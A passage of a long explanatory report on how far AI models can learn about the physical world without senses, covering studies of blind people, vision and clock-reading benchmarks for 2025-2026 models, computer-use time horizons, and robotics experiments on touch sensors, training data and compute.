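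In an earlier study, Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked 20 people born blind, and two groups of sighted people, to sort and compare animals by size, shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted groups largely agreed about everything except colour. This is odd if blind people learn what animals look like by remembering what others tell them, because sighted people found colour the easiest property to put into words. The pattern of disagreements suggested that the blind participants had inferred an animal's appearance from its kind and habitat, reasoning, for example, that a bat has the skin of a mammal and the shape of a bird.

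So a mind with language and the ability to reason can fill in much of what it has never sensed, but not everything. In 2011, Richard Held, Pawan Sinha and colleagues tested five young people in India, aged 8 to 17, soon after surgery had given them sight for the first time. Each felt a block without seeing it and then had to pick it out by eye from a pair. They chose correctly 58% of the time, not reliably better than guessing, though they could match one seen block to another 92% of the time. Some were retested later and had improved markedly, in one case within a week. At first they couldn't tell from touch what a shape would look like, but they needed little visual experience to make the connection.

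The comparison between language models and people born blind is limited because the models lack far more than sight. People born blind can still touch, hear, balance, feel hunger and move around. Even Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, kept her sense of touch and the use of her body. The evidence from blindness shows that human-level intelligence does not require sight, but it does not show whether a mind could do without all the senses at once, and no human case could settle that.

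### What a model can learn from words alone

Language models come closer to having no senses at all. Raja Marjieh, Ilia Sucholutsky and colleagues asked three of them, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to rate how similar pairs of sensations are, using only written descriptions such as a colour's computer code. They then compared the ratings with those of people who had experienced the sensations. The comparisons covered pitch, loudness, colour, consonant sounds, taste and timbre (the quality that distinguishes a violin from a trumpet).

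The ratings correlated with human ones in all six areas. Plotting the colour ratings so that similar colours lay close together produced the familiar colour wheel. The pitch ratings formed a spiral, with notes an octave apart close to each other, as they are for human listeners. GPT-4 had trained on images as well as text, but this gave it no particular advantage with colours.

People have written a great deal about colour codes and musical notes, so these may be unusually easy cases for a model that learns from text. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Qihui Xu and colleagues tested models from OpenAI and Google on a much wider range of words. They had the models rate about 4,400 English words that thousands of people had already rated on many scales. Some scales had little to do with the senses, such as how pleasant a word's meaning is. Others covered how much people experience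 what the word refers to by sight, smell or touch, or which parts of the body they use to interact with it.

The models agreed best with people on the scales unrelated to the senses, less well on the sensory scales, and least on those about bodily action, as one would expect if text leaves out part of what people learn through their bodies. Models with visual training came closer to human ratings on scales related to vision, but they also differ from the others in size and method, so vision may not explain all of the improvement. People who rate how much they use their feet to deal with a football are also reporting personal experience, which a model can only imitate. A poor score on that scale therefore doesn't show that the model would misunderstand a question about football.

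In 2023 Chengxu Zhuang, Evelina Fedorenko and Jacob Andreas ran something close to the controlled comparison proposed in the first section. They trained a range of small language models on datasets of different sizes, with and without accompanying images, and tested how well each had learned word meanings. Images helped, but almost only when there was little text to learn from. With more text, the advantage shrank, and in some cases the information in the text cancelled it out.

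If that result holds for larger models, images and text can substitute for each other to some extent. A child who has heard 40 million words gains a lot from seeing what they refer to, while a model trained on trillions of words may have learned most of the same things from descriptions. But the experiment tested word meanings and used still images, so it doesn't show whether training a model on thousands of hours of video of liquids being poured would make it better at predicting a spill.

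Researchers can no longer answer this question by testing the leading models, because developers train those models on images as well as text, and often on sound and video. When one correctly predicts that a tall glass will tip over, nobody outside the company can tell whether it learned this from sentences or from pictures. The mathematical proofs of 2026 show how far a machine can get without a body, but for the same reason they don't show how far it could get with text alone. The training on images also means that having only read about the world no longer adequately explains a current model's mistakes about physical space.

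### Sixty-one hours from one child's head

Another way to find out what the senses contribute is to train a network on what one child saw and heard. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University did this in a 2024 paper in *Science*. They used recordings from a camera that an Australian boy called Sam wore on his head for a couple of hours a week between the ages of 6 and 25 months. From 61 hours of video, about 1% of his waking hours, they took 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed remarks, mostly by his parents.

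The network had no built-in knowledge of objects or grammar. It was trained to give similar internal descriptions to a frame and the words spoken at that moment, and different ones to frames and words that didn't occur together. The researchers tested it by giving it a word such as "ball" and four frames from Sam's recordings. Over 22 words, it picked the right frame 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, scored 66.7%.

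So a general-purpose learning method can learn the meanings of some everyday words from a small amount of ordinary experience. But it did not learn them as a child does. Its accuracy fell to about 35% on clean images of objects that weren't from Sam's home, whereas a two-year-old who knows the word "ball" recognises unfamiliar balls. Two of the researchers, Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake, trained other networks on 200 hours of video from a single child, without any words. On average, the best of these reached about 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet.

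The scores suggest that networks can learn a lot from a modest amount of the right visual data. But the networks received the video passively, while Sam had shaped it by turning towards what interested him, picking things up and bringing them closer. His parents also named the things he was looking at. So although the networks had no bodies, they learned partly from the behaviour of a child who did.

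### Could there be thought without any senses?

Philosophers have a more general argument that text can't be enough. In 1990 Stevan Harnad compared a computer that handles symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition is just more characters, so the learner never connects them to anything outside the dictionary. Harnad concluded that at least some symbols have to connect to the world through the senses.

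David Chalmers challenges this in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, an address to the American Philosophical Association published in 2023. He argues that a "pure thinker", a being that can't sense at all, could exist in principle. Avicenna offered an early version of this idea in the eleventh century. He imagined a man created in mid-air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that he felt nothing, and held that this man would still know that he existed. A pure thinker could plausibly think about mathematics too, because understanding what a prime number is doesn't seem to depend on having seen or touched anything.

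Chalmers accepts that a pure thinker would be severely limited. It couldn't have the concept of red that people get from seeing red things, and it is unclear how much it could think about particular objects around it. He concludes that if language models don't think, a lack of senses alone can't be the reason, but he doesn't claim that they do think.

This answers the claim that intelligence without senses is impossible, but a forecaster needs only a weaker claim. LeCun can accept that a pure thinker is possible and still maintain that training on text is a hopelessly inefficient way to build a system that can do a plumber's job, or even a physicist's. A language model also differs somewhat from the learner in Harnad's example, because it learns from text written by people who could see and touch, and the patterns in their writing reflect the world they were describing. Marjieh's colour wheel,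 for example, came out of the text even though nobody had put it there.

### The bet on 2029

In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. They were betting on whether a machine could pass for human without human experience. It was the first wager on the website Long Bets. Each staked $10,000, and the money goes to the winner's chosen charity.

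Their test is much harder than most others with the same name. Three judges each hold a two-hour typed conversation with the computer and with each of three people, for a total of 24 hours of interviews. The computer has to convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat those of at least two of the people.

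Kapor argued that people are physical creatures, and that perception of their surroundings shapes their experience as much as thinking does. He added that their emotions are partly bodily and that they have never put much of what they know into words. He concluded that a judge who asked about such things for two hours should be able to expose a machine that had only read about them. Kurzweil replied that by 2029 engineers would have copied the workings of the brain in enough detail to reproduce human intelligence, and that a machine could also have a body, real or virtual.

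Neither man foresaw a machine that would learn to converse mainly from text. A language model is trained on thousands of accounts of stubbed toes and first kisses, and the test only requires it to talk about them convincingly. People born blind can discuss sight fluently and sensibly, which suggests that this is possible. A win for Kurzweil would show that a machine can converse without bodily experience, but would reveal little about whether it could cross a room.

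Short tests already favour Kurzweil. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had people chat with a person and a machine simultaneously for five minutes, then decide which was which. When instructed to play a shy young person who knew a lot about internet culture, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed as the human 73% of the time, more often than the actual people did. Without those instructions, it passed 36% of the time. The result doesn't settle the bet, which runs until the end of 2029, because each of Kapor's judges would have two hours with the machine, and the volunteers were not experts at detecting machines.

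## How well do today's AI models perceive?

The leading language models now take in images as well as text, and many also take in sound and video. Several recent tests measure how well they perceive these inputs, using tasks that require little knowledge.

### How an image becomes tokens

A language model works on tokens, so software has to convert a picture into something similar. In a typical design, the software shrinks the image if it is too large and cuts it into small square patches. A separate neural network, the vision encoder, turns the patches into lists of numbers, which the language model processes alongside the words of the question. For sound, software slices the recording into fractions of a second and measures the strength of each pitch in each slice. An encoder then turns those measurements into tokens.

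Detail can disappear at every stage. For example, shrinking an image blurs small print. Claude Opus 4.7, from spring 2026, accepts images up to 2,576 pixels along the longer side. This is more than three times the resolution of earlier Claude models, according to Roboflow's *Claude Opus 4.7 vs GPT-5.5*, and helps with dense diagrams and screenshots.

Video loses much more. Qwen, Alibaba's model-building team, sets its Qwen3.8-27B model to take two frames a second by default, and recommends raising the limit to 224,000 tokens for videos that last an hour or so:

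224,000 tokens / (3,600 seconds × 2 frames per second) ≈ 31 tokens per frame

A single large photograph can take up more than a thousand tokens.

The model can lose more detail when it reasons, because it reasons mostly in words. In *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) call this the "verbalization bottleneck". Words can convey that a car is red, but not the exact curve of a jigsaw piece.

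### Puzzles for small children

A model can do well on many image tests without seeing much. One model scored 42.9% on MMMU, a set of university-level questions about pictures, without being shown the pictures. To test sight separately from knowledge, Chen and colleagues collected 388 puzzles that require almost no knowledge, such as spotting the odd one out or counting stacked blocks. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1% on these puzzles. The best model in January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, although it had scored 92.8% on MMMU. GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%.

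In one puzzle, tangled lines connect a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. The cup's line leads to the blue bin, the newspaper's to the yellow and the apple core's to the green. Gemini got the newspaper right but swapped the other two. Its written reasoning traced the cup's line down the left side, along the bottom and up to the green bin, so it must have switched lines at a crossing. A person can follow the line with a finger without having to describe the path in words.

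The researchers also gave 20 of the puzzles to 80 children from one school. Most models did worse than the average three-year-old, and Gemini scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds. *KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar gap the same month on different visual tasks, where children aged six and seven averaged 95.3 and GPT-5 averaged 67.3.

The bottleneck explains some of these errors. Models did fairly well when a puzzle followed a rule they could put into words, such as a shape that turns by a fixed amount each time. They did badly at counting stacked blocks, where the best score was 20.5%. Words don't seem to be the whole problem, though, because image generators can draw the answer and also did badly. Chen and colleagues tested three of them on adapted versions of the puzzles. The best scored 18.3% overall, and none solved a single maze.

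### What happens when models can use code

By August 2026 these scores were badly out of date. Qwen's release notes for its largest model, reproduced in Tabbit's *Qwen3.8 Max* (2026), give BabyVision scores with and without a code interpreter, which lets a model write programs and run them on the image. The table also includes Qwen's figures for the smaller Qwen3.8-27B.

| | Without code | With code |
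|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 42.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.9% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.5% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 82.0% | 91.3% |
| Adults | 94.1% | – |

With code, a model can enlarge one corner of a picture, compare two shapes pixel by pixel, or run a path-finding program on a maze. *Section 6*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists image cropping and standard Python image libraries among the tools available in its vision tests. Fable 5 is good at writing a program that follows a tangled line, though it does this poorly by itself. Using code closed 48 points of the 52-point gap between Fable 5 and the adults.

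Chen and colleagues released their puzzles publicly, so developers could have trained models on them or on similar ones. Some of the improvement may therefore be limited to this type of puzzle.

### Five-legged animals, supermarket shelves and clocks

Other tests suggest broader but uneven improvement. VLMsAreBiased tests whether models can count features in altered pictures of familiar things, such as the legs of a five-legged animal. A model that relies on prior knowledge of animals will answer four. Qwen3.8-Max scored 88.3%, compared with 36.6% for Qwen3.7-Plus, from the previous generation. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 59.8%.

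*ZeroBench* is much harder, because its creators kept only questions that the leading models of the time couldn't answer. In one, the model has to work out from a photograph of supermarket shelves how much a loyalty card would save a shopper who bought every bottle of a certain brand on the top three shelves. It has to find the bottles, read two prices for each and add up the differences. A year after the test's release, the best model answered 19% of the questions correctly at least once in five tries, but only 6% on all five. By August 2026, the best at-least-once score was 24% without code and 49% with it.

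Models initially scored zero on ZeroBench because of how its creators chose the questions, so that score doesn't show how far the models were behind people. The test's 334 easier sub-questions are more informative. ZeroBench reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best early score on these, 24.3%, and Qwen3.8-Max has since scored 48.5%.

IPTC (2026), a research centre in Madrid, divides reading a clock into finding the hands, judging where they point and converting that into a time. At 2:40, the minute hand is 240 degrees clockwise from the 12 and the hour hand 80 degrees. A model that measures both angles perfectly but confuses the hands will read the time as about 8:13.

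In September 2025, the best AI model scored 13.3% on ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, compared with 89.1% for people (The Decoder). By April 2026, the top score was 50.6%, by GPT-5.4 (Agarwal, 2026, *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time*). OpenAI has since released several stronger models, so the current best is probably higher.

Longer reasoning didn't help models read clocks. On the leaderboard in ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, while GPT-5 at high reasoning effort scored 11.1%. Qwen3-VL scored 39.4% in its ordinary version and 14.4% in its "thinking" version. Longer reasoning won't correct an angle the model misjudged at the start, but that doesn't explain why the scores fell.

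The newest models have improved again. In November, Roboflow's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) reported scores of 94.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 93.6% for GPT-6.2 Sol. In July, Roboflow's *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* had reported visual reasoning scores of 74.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 71.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Roboflow didn't change the test in between, the leading error rate fell from about one in four to one in seventeen within four months. In July, models were still much better at reading text than at locating it. Claude Opus 5 transcribed text with 92.7% accuracy but scored 40.5% at marking where it was on the page.

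### Video, physical prediction and sound

TVBench questions depend on the order of events in a video, so a model can't answer them from a single frame. One type of question uses a game in which someone hides an object under one of several cups and shuffles them. The model has to follow each swap to know where the object ends up. If it sees only two frames a second, a quick swap can fall entirely between frames, and if the cups look alike, the model can't recover the swap by reasoning. In Qwen's August comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest TVBench score, at 83.2%, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest, at 61.5%.

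AI models handle long videos better than one might expect. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro, by then an old model, correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Most questions depend on only a few moments, regardless of the video's length.

Beyond Meta's tests of impossible events, described in the previous section, there is little evidence of how well models predict physical events. Qwen3.8-Max scored 83.5% on PhyX, a set of physics problems with pictures, but a model can solve many of those with textbook knowledge. A high score doesn't show that it could look at an overfilled tray and predict which glass will fall.

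For hearing, the most detailed scores come from *A Definition of AGI*, which gives each of ten abilities up to 10 points. GPT-4 got no points for vision or hearing. GPT-5 got 4 for vision and 6 for hearing, compared with 7 for reasoning about unfamiliar problems and 10 for mathematics. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) breaks the two perceptual scores down:

| Ability | Part | Weight | GPT-5 |
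|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | Interpreting images and video | 40% | 50% |
| Vision | Generating images and video | 30% | 67% |
| Vision | Visual reasoning | 20% | 0% |
| Vision | Scanning a complicated scene | 10% | 0% |
| Hearing | Recognising speech | 40% | 100% |
| Hearing | Quality of its own voice | 30% | 67% |
| Hearing | Telling speech sounds apart | 10% | 0% |
| Hearing | Rhythm | 10% | 0% |
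| Hearing | Musical judgement | 10% | 0% |

Half of GPT-5's points for vision came from drawing and a third of its points for hearing came from speaking, neither of which is perception. Without them, it scored 20 of the remaining 70 points for vision (29%) and 40 of 70 for hearing (57%). Perception still wasn't its weakest area, since it scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

These scores are for a model from August 2025. The zero for visual reasoning is clearly out of date, given the results on BabyVision and Roboflow's test. The zeros for hearing may be out of date too, but there is less evidence. How well a model transcribes speech is a poor guide to how well it hears in other ways. A mechanic listening for a worn bearing, for example, needs to hear differences that a transcript leaves out.

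The parts can be combined in different ways. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* also uses a geometric mean, which falls close to zero if any part does. This lowers GPT-5's vision score from 40% to about 1%. The geometric mean is closer to the rule in the first section, under which the slowest ability sets the date for a machine that can do everything.

### Screens and roads compared with software

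METR's 2025 comparison applied its time horizons, the length of task a system completes half the time, to nine existing tests and to data on Tesla's driver-assistance software:

| Kind of task | 50% horizon in early 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar, but about 2 years behind |
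| Driving a Tesla | Measured differently | Doubling about every 20 months |

Poor sight may not be the main reason why computer use lagged. In METR's two tests of it, models did about as badly on WebArena, where they can read a page's underlying structure as text, as on OSWorld, where they work from screenshots. The OSWorld paper reports inaccurate mouse clicks in 75% of the failures it examined. A model that clicks in the wrong place may have recognised the button correctly but misjudged its position.

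METR had too few tests of this kind to know whether the weaker areas would catch up. AI scores on OSWorld have since passed the human level. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* reports that people scored about 73%, taking a median of 112 seconds per task, while the best AI systems of 2025 scored a little over 40%. In August 2026, Qwen3.8-Max scored 86.1% and Claude Fable 5 scored 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark.

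METR's method gives a rough idea of what that means in time horizons. For tests without detailed results, METR assumed that each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8. If the score rose from 42% to 86%, then

odds of success: 0.42 / 0.58 ≈ 0.7, rising to 0.86 / 0.14 ≈ 6.1

log(6.1 / 0.7) / log(1.8) ≈ 3.6 doublings

The horizon for computer use would then be about 15 minutes, while the leading software horizon was 16 hours or more by October. The software horizon would still be about 60 times as long, which is within the range METR found in 2025. The estimate is crude because it treats every task as two minutes long and the two versions of the test as equally hard. But it agrees with the results on OSWorld 2.0, a harder successor, where Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed only 20.6% of tasks. On its current page, METR still describes its findings in other fields as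 similar exponential trends at different levels.

Driving is the exception, because it improved much more slowly. It depends heavily on perception, but a self-driving car also has to react within a fraction of a second, use a computer small enough to fit inside it, and work reliably for hours, so perception alone can't explain the slow progress.

### Behind in level, but not in speed

At the start of 2026, perception was well behind reasoning. During the year, perception improved at least as fast as reasoning on most of these tests, although researchers had often designed them around the models' weaknesses, which left a lot of room for improvement. The best models probably no longer see worse than a six-year-old or use a computer worse than an ordinary person. But in August the best BabyVision score without code was still 12 points below the adults' score, and models still couldn't answer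 most ZeroBench questions. Reasoning tests have hardly any room left for improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath.

Greater size explains only a small part of the improvement. Among the Qwen3-VL models that Chen and colleagues tested, BabyVision scores rose from 14.6% with 4 billion parameters to 17.4% with 32 billion and 22.2% with 235 billion. Qwen3.8-27B later scored 65.7% without code, about 37 points more than the 28.9% scored by its predecessor of the same size. Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, scored another 16 points higher.

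The cause of the 37-point difference is less clear. Better visual data is an obvious candidate, but *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* notes that Alibaba has not disclosed the larger model's training data or methods. The smaller model may have trained with far more compute than its predecessor, or learned from a larger model's answers. Chen and colleagues ran a small experiment with known training data. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,400 similar puzzles for about three days on eight chips, rewarding correct answers. Its score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%. It improved at matching shapes and completing patterns, but its score for following lines fell slightly. The training mainly encourages longer reasoning in words, which helps little with following lines.

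Tools helped some models much more than others. They added 53 points to Claude Opus 4.8's BabyVision score but only 9 to Qwen3.8-Max's, which was already high without them.

These results fit poorly with the view that perception needs more computing power than reasoning does. Without code, Qwen3.8-27B matched GPT-5.6 Sol on BabyVision, a test made up of simple visual puzzles, although OpenAI's model is almost certainly much larger. On Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge and reasoning, the smaller model scored well below GPT-5.6 Sol, at 30.8% compared with 47.2%. However, Moravec's estimate covered far more than these puzzles require.

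For forecasts of desk work, it makes little difference whether a model sees the answer directly or writes a program to find it, because accounting software can take a minute to examine a receipt. The difference matters more for physical work, where a robot holding a wet glass can't stop to write code when the glass begins to slip.

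## What holds robots back: sensors, data or computing power?

A person tightens her grip on a slipping wet glass without thinking. A robot might drop it because its fingers can't feel the slip, because it has had too little practice with slipping glasses, or because its model is too small or too slow to respond well. Roboticists have defended all three explanations. Several experiments from 2026 varied one of these factors and held most of the others fixed, so the debate no longer depends on analogies with people and language models.

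### The case for sensors

In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argues that touch matters for dexterity. The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some respond to steady pressure, others respond to changes, and one kind detects the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With numb fingertips, she fumbles, fails to pick up a match that fell on the table, and takes about four times as long. She eventually lights one, though she can still feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand.

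Brooks also disputes the common claim that speech recognition, image recognition and language models succeeded because engineers stopped building in their own ideas and let the system learn from raw data. He argues that engineers had prepared the data in each case. Speech software separates the pitches in a recording with techniques from telephone engineering. Image software arranges pixels in a grid, and a convolutional network like AlexNet looks for the same patterns everywhere in that grid, a design inspired by the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Language models start from tokens.

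All of this built on long experience of recording sound, pictures and text for people elsewhere. Nobody has comparable experience of recording touch and playing it back. Brooks therefore thought Figure and Tesla were collecting the wrong data by training humanoid robots on video of people's hands. He expected the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

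His point about preparation is open to challenge, because a grid of pixels is just the layout of the camera's sensor and involves hardly any preparation. Many newer vision models also drop most of the structure of a convolutional network. They learn how the patches of an image relate, which takes more training images. Built-in structure therefore saves data, but models can learn without much of it. If touch works the same way, robots without a good front end for touch could still learn from it, but they would need more data.

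An experiment at the Toyota Research Institute bears on both of Brooks's arguments. Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026), in *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, trained a robot arm to imitate about 200 successful demonstrations of each task. They then varied whether it had cameras on its wrist and cheap pressure pads on its two fingers. It always had cameras viewing the scene. These are its success rates over 60 attempts at each of three tasks:

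| Task | Scene cameras only | With touch | With wrist cameras | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a marker out of an opaque bag | 22% | 82% | 50% | 72% |
| Insert a plug | 15% | 47% | 33% | 50% |
| Wipe a whiteboard | 22% | 72% | 47% | 65% |

Touch helped more than a close-up view did. Touch made no difference when the robot only had to put a rigid block in a box, where the cameras captured everything that mattered. So Brooks was right that video leaves out something a robot needs for some tasks.

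But the team had no special front end for touch. Each pad produced a map of 32 by 16 pressure readings, which the software treated as a small greyscale image and fed to a network trained on ordinary pictures. Together, the two pads had 1,024 sensing points, about as many as one human fingertip. Yang and colleagues used only one robot, one kind of sensor and one training run per condition. Even with touch, the robot failed to insert the plug about half the time, so its sensors can't have been the only problem.

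A general-purpose model can use touch too. In *GPT-6-Astra Understands Touch and Outperform Vision-Tactile-Language-Action Models*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control a simulated robot without further training, using advice it had written itself from expert demonstrations. The model pushed a tube into a hole in 31% of attempts without touch and 99% with it. Brooks's argument is stronger here, because the model received prepared summaries of the touch signal, such as where and how deeply each fingertip was indented, as well as the raw images. The experiment doesn't show how well it would have done without the summaries.

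Better sensors are also coming onto the market. Asian Robotics Review's *Impatient for Results?* describes a robot hand from the Singapore company Sharpa, which the company says has more than 1,000 sensors per fingertip. That is as many as a human fingertip has, though human skin also senses stretch, heat and pain.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation*, used a Sharpa hand for five delicate tasks, including turning a single page and screwing in a light bulb. They reduced its detailed touch signal to four numbers per finger, to match the simple glove that people wore for the demonstrations. Their robot still succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 29% for the best rival method, which also used touch. Twenty numbers for the whole hand were enough to achieve this, so sensor density was not what held the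 rival back. The robot learned from 1,000 human demonstrations of each task, and it was still improving as the team added more.

### The case for data

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, calculated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the training data of a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset at the time, which paired video with the robot's movements, came to about one year. At that rate of collection, he wrote, a robot equivalent of ChatGPT would be ready in 100,000 years.

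Companies have three main ways to get more, and Goldberg sees a problem with each:

- **Remote operation.** A person steers the robot through a task such as folding a towel, over and over again. The recordings are exact, but they take skill and accumulate only as fast as people work. The operator usually feels little or nothing of what the robot touches. Brooks quotes a colleague, Benjie Holson, who guesses that this method gives a precision of 1 to 3 centimetres.
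- **Simulation.** It works well for flying, walking and even backflips. It works badly for handling objects, because friction and tiny deformations are hard to model, and an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass or drops it.
- **Human video.** YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of it. But software can't yet recover precise finger movements from a flat image, and video contains no record of force.

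Goldberg prefers a fourth source of data, robots that already do paid work. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, had collected 22 years' worth of data in four years from machines that sort parcels.

The gap has shrunk quickly since he wrote. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) describes a model trained on about 20,000 hours of robot data, and Xiaomi passed 100,000 hours with *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026). The start-up Generalist reported 270,000 hours in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* and 500,000 for its successor, GEN-1.

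| Collection | Hours | Years of continuous recording |
|---|---|---|
| Largest robot dataset in August 2025, according to Goldberg | About 9,000 | 1 |
| *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* | 20,000 | 2 |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | Over 100,000 | 11 |
| Ambi Robotics | About 200,000 | 22 |
| GEN-0 | 270,000 | 31 |
| GEN-1 | 500,000 | 57 |
| Vision-language training data, according to Goldberg | About 880 million | 100,000 |

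GEN-1 brings the ratio down from 100,000 to about 1,750, so Generalist's collection would have to double about 10.8 more times to match the language data. According to The Robot Report, GEN-1 came out five months after GEN-0, which means the collection was doubling about every 5.6 months. At that pace it would match the language data in about five years. Two figures from one company are weak evidence of a trend, and each new hour of data takes human labour. But even at $20 an hour, 880 million hours would cost about $18 billion, which the largest technology companies could afford.

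The totals also count different kinds of data. Xiaomi's hours come mostly from people using handheld grippers with cameras, not from robots. Ambi's come from one narrow job. Nobody knows whether a robot needs as much data as a language model. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* similarly compares 15 trillion tokens for a language model with about a million recorded episodes for robots. But an episode can contain hundreds of images, so the real gap is smaller than the difference between those two numbers.

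The data shortage was worst for touch, but people have begun to record it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TouchScale*, recorded 500 hours of about 20 people doing everyday tasks in gloves with 880 pressure points per hand. Earlier datasets of this kind had fewer than 40 hours. They used the recordings to prepare a robot's model for four contact-heavy tasks, such as inserting and wiping. The robot succeeded 22.5% of the time without the recordings, 30% with a fifth of them and 57.5% with all of them. The sensors stayed the same throughout, so the whole gain came from data.

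Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) separate sensors from data even more clearly in *Spark-0*. They recorded 1,000 hours with similar gloves and trained two models on the same video with the same compute. One model also had to work out from each image where the hand was pressing on something. On a simulated humanoid without touch sensors, the model trained with touch succeeded 71.7% of the time and the other 52.5%. A robot can apparently learn what contact looks like from human touch data, and then do without some of the sensors. On a real robot with touch sensors, the gain was smaller, from 44% to 52%.

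Both projects came after Brooks's essay and weaken his claim that nobody records touch. But the TouchScale gloves measure only pressure at right angles to the skin, so they miss the sideways pull of a sliding object.

Developers can also generate data. The software in *ViTacWorld* (2026) simulates what a robot's cameras and touch sensors would record during new attempts at a task. Two rounds of these simulated attempts raised a robot's average success rate from 43% to 79.5%. A version of the robot without touch gained nearly as much, 34.5 percentage points instead of 36.5. *FELT* (2026) describes software that estimates the touch signal from video, and robots that used its estimates did better than robots with vision alone. But the software had to learn from recordings that paired video with real touch, so people still have to collect some real touch data.

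### The case for computing power

Most of these robots run on a vision-language-action model, which turns images and an instruction into movements. Xiaomi's works like this:

1. A vision-language model, of the kind described in the previous section, processes the camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf".
2. A smaller action network receives the result, along with the current positions of the robot's joints.
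3. The action network starts from random numbers, one for each part of each movement, and adjusts them in five steps until they form a plausible sequence.
4. The robot carries out some or all of the sequence, takes new images and starts again.

To train the action network, Xiaomi's engineers take a recorded movement A and some random noise ε, and mix them in a proportion τ between 0 and 1:

mixture = τA + (1 − τ)ε

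The network takes the mixture as input and learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the real movement. If the noise for one joint is 0.3 and the demonstrator moved that joint by 0.8, the difference is 0.5, so each of the five steps should add 0.1.

Xiaomi's engineers concluded that data was the main bottleneck after testing models of 2.6, 5.1 and 10.5 billion parameters on 20,000 hours of recordings. Using more computing power to train larger models reduced the error in predicting movements, but adding data reduced it more. With only an eighth or a quarter of the recordings, the model began to memorise them and got worse on new ones.

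Other developers also find steady gains from data. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* reports no sign of saturation at 20,000 hours of data. Generalist fitted a curve that predicts a model's error on a task from the amount of training data, much as language-model developers do. Its GEN-0 announcement has the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". But these curves mostly describe errors in predicting the next movement, and a robot with a very low average error can still drop a glass if the error comes at the moment of contact. Xiaomi did find, however, that its models that predicted movements better also succeeded more often on real robots in unfamiliar rooms.

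Robot models use very little compute by the standards of language models. A common rule puts training at about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token. If Xiaomi's largest model looked at one moment from every second of its recordings, and each moment took 500 tokens, then

100,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 500 tokens ≈ 1.8 × 10¹¹ tokens

6 × 10¹⁰ parameters × 1.8 × 10¹¹ tokens ≈ 10²² FLOP

The largest language models have used more than 10²⁶ operations, or ten thousand times as many as the robot model. Even if the robot model went through its recordings ten times, the ratio would still be a thousand. Developers could easily use more compute to train robots, and the fact that they haven't suggests that they don't expect it to help much without more data.

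A much bigger model can help in a different way, by bringing knowledge from text and pictures. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleVLA*, attached the same action network to vision-language models of between 2 billion and 552 billion parameters. Comparing two of their simulated tests shows how far size can replace data:

| | Household objects on a table | Unfamiliar kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, few demonstrations | 55% (10 per task) | 23% (30 per task) |
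| Small model, more demonstrations | 86% (50 per task) | 43% (100 per task) |
| Largest model, few demonstrations | 88% (10 per task) | 31% (30 per task) |

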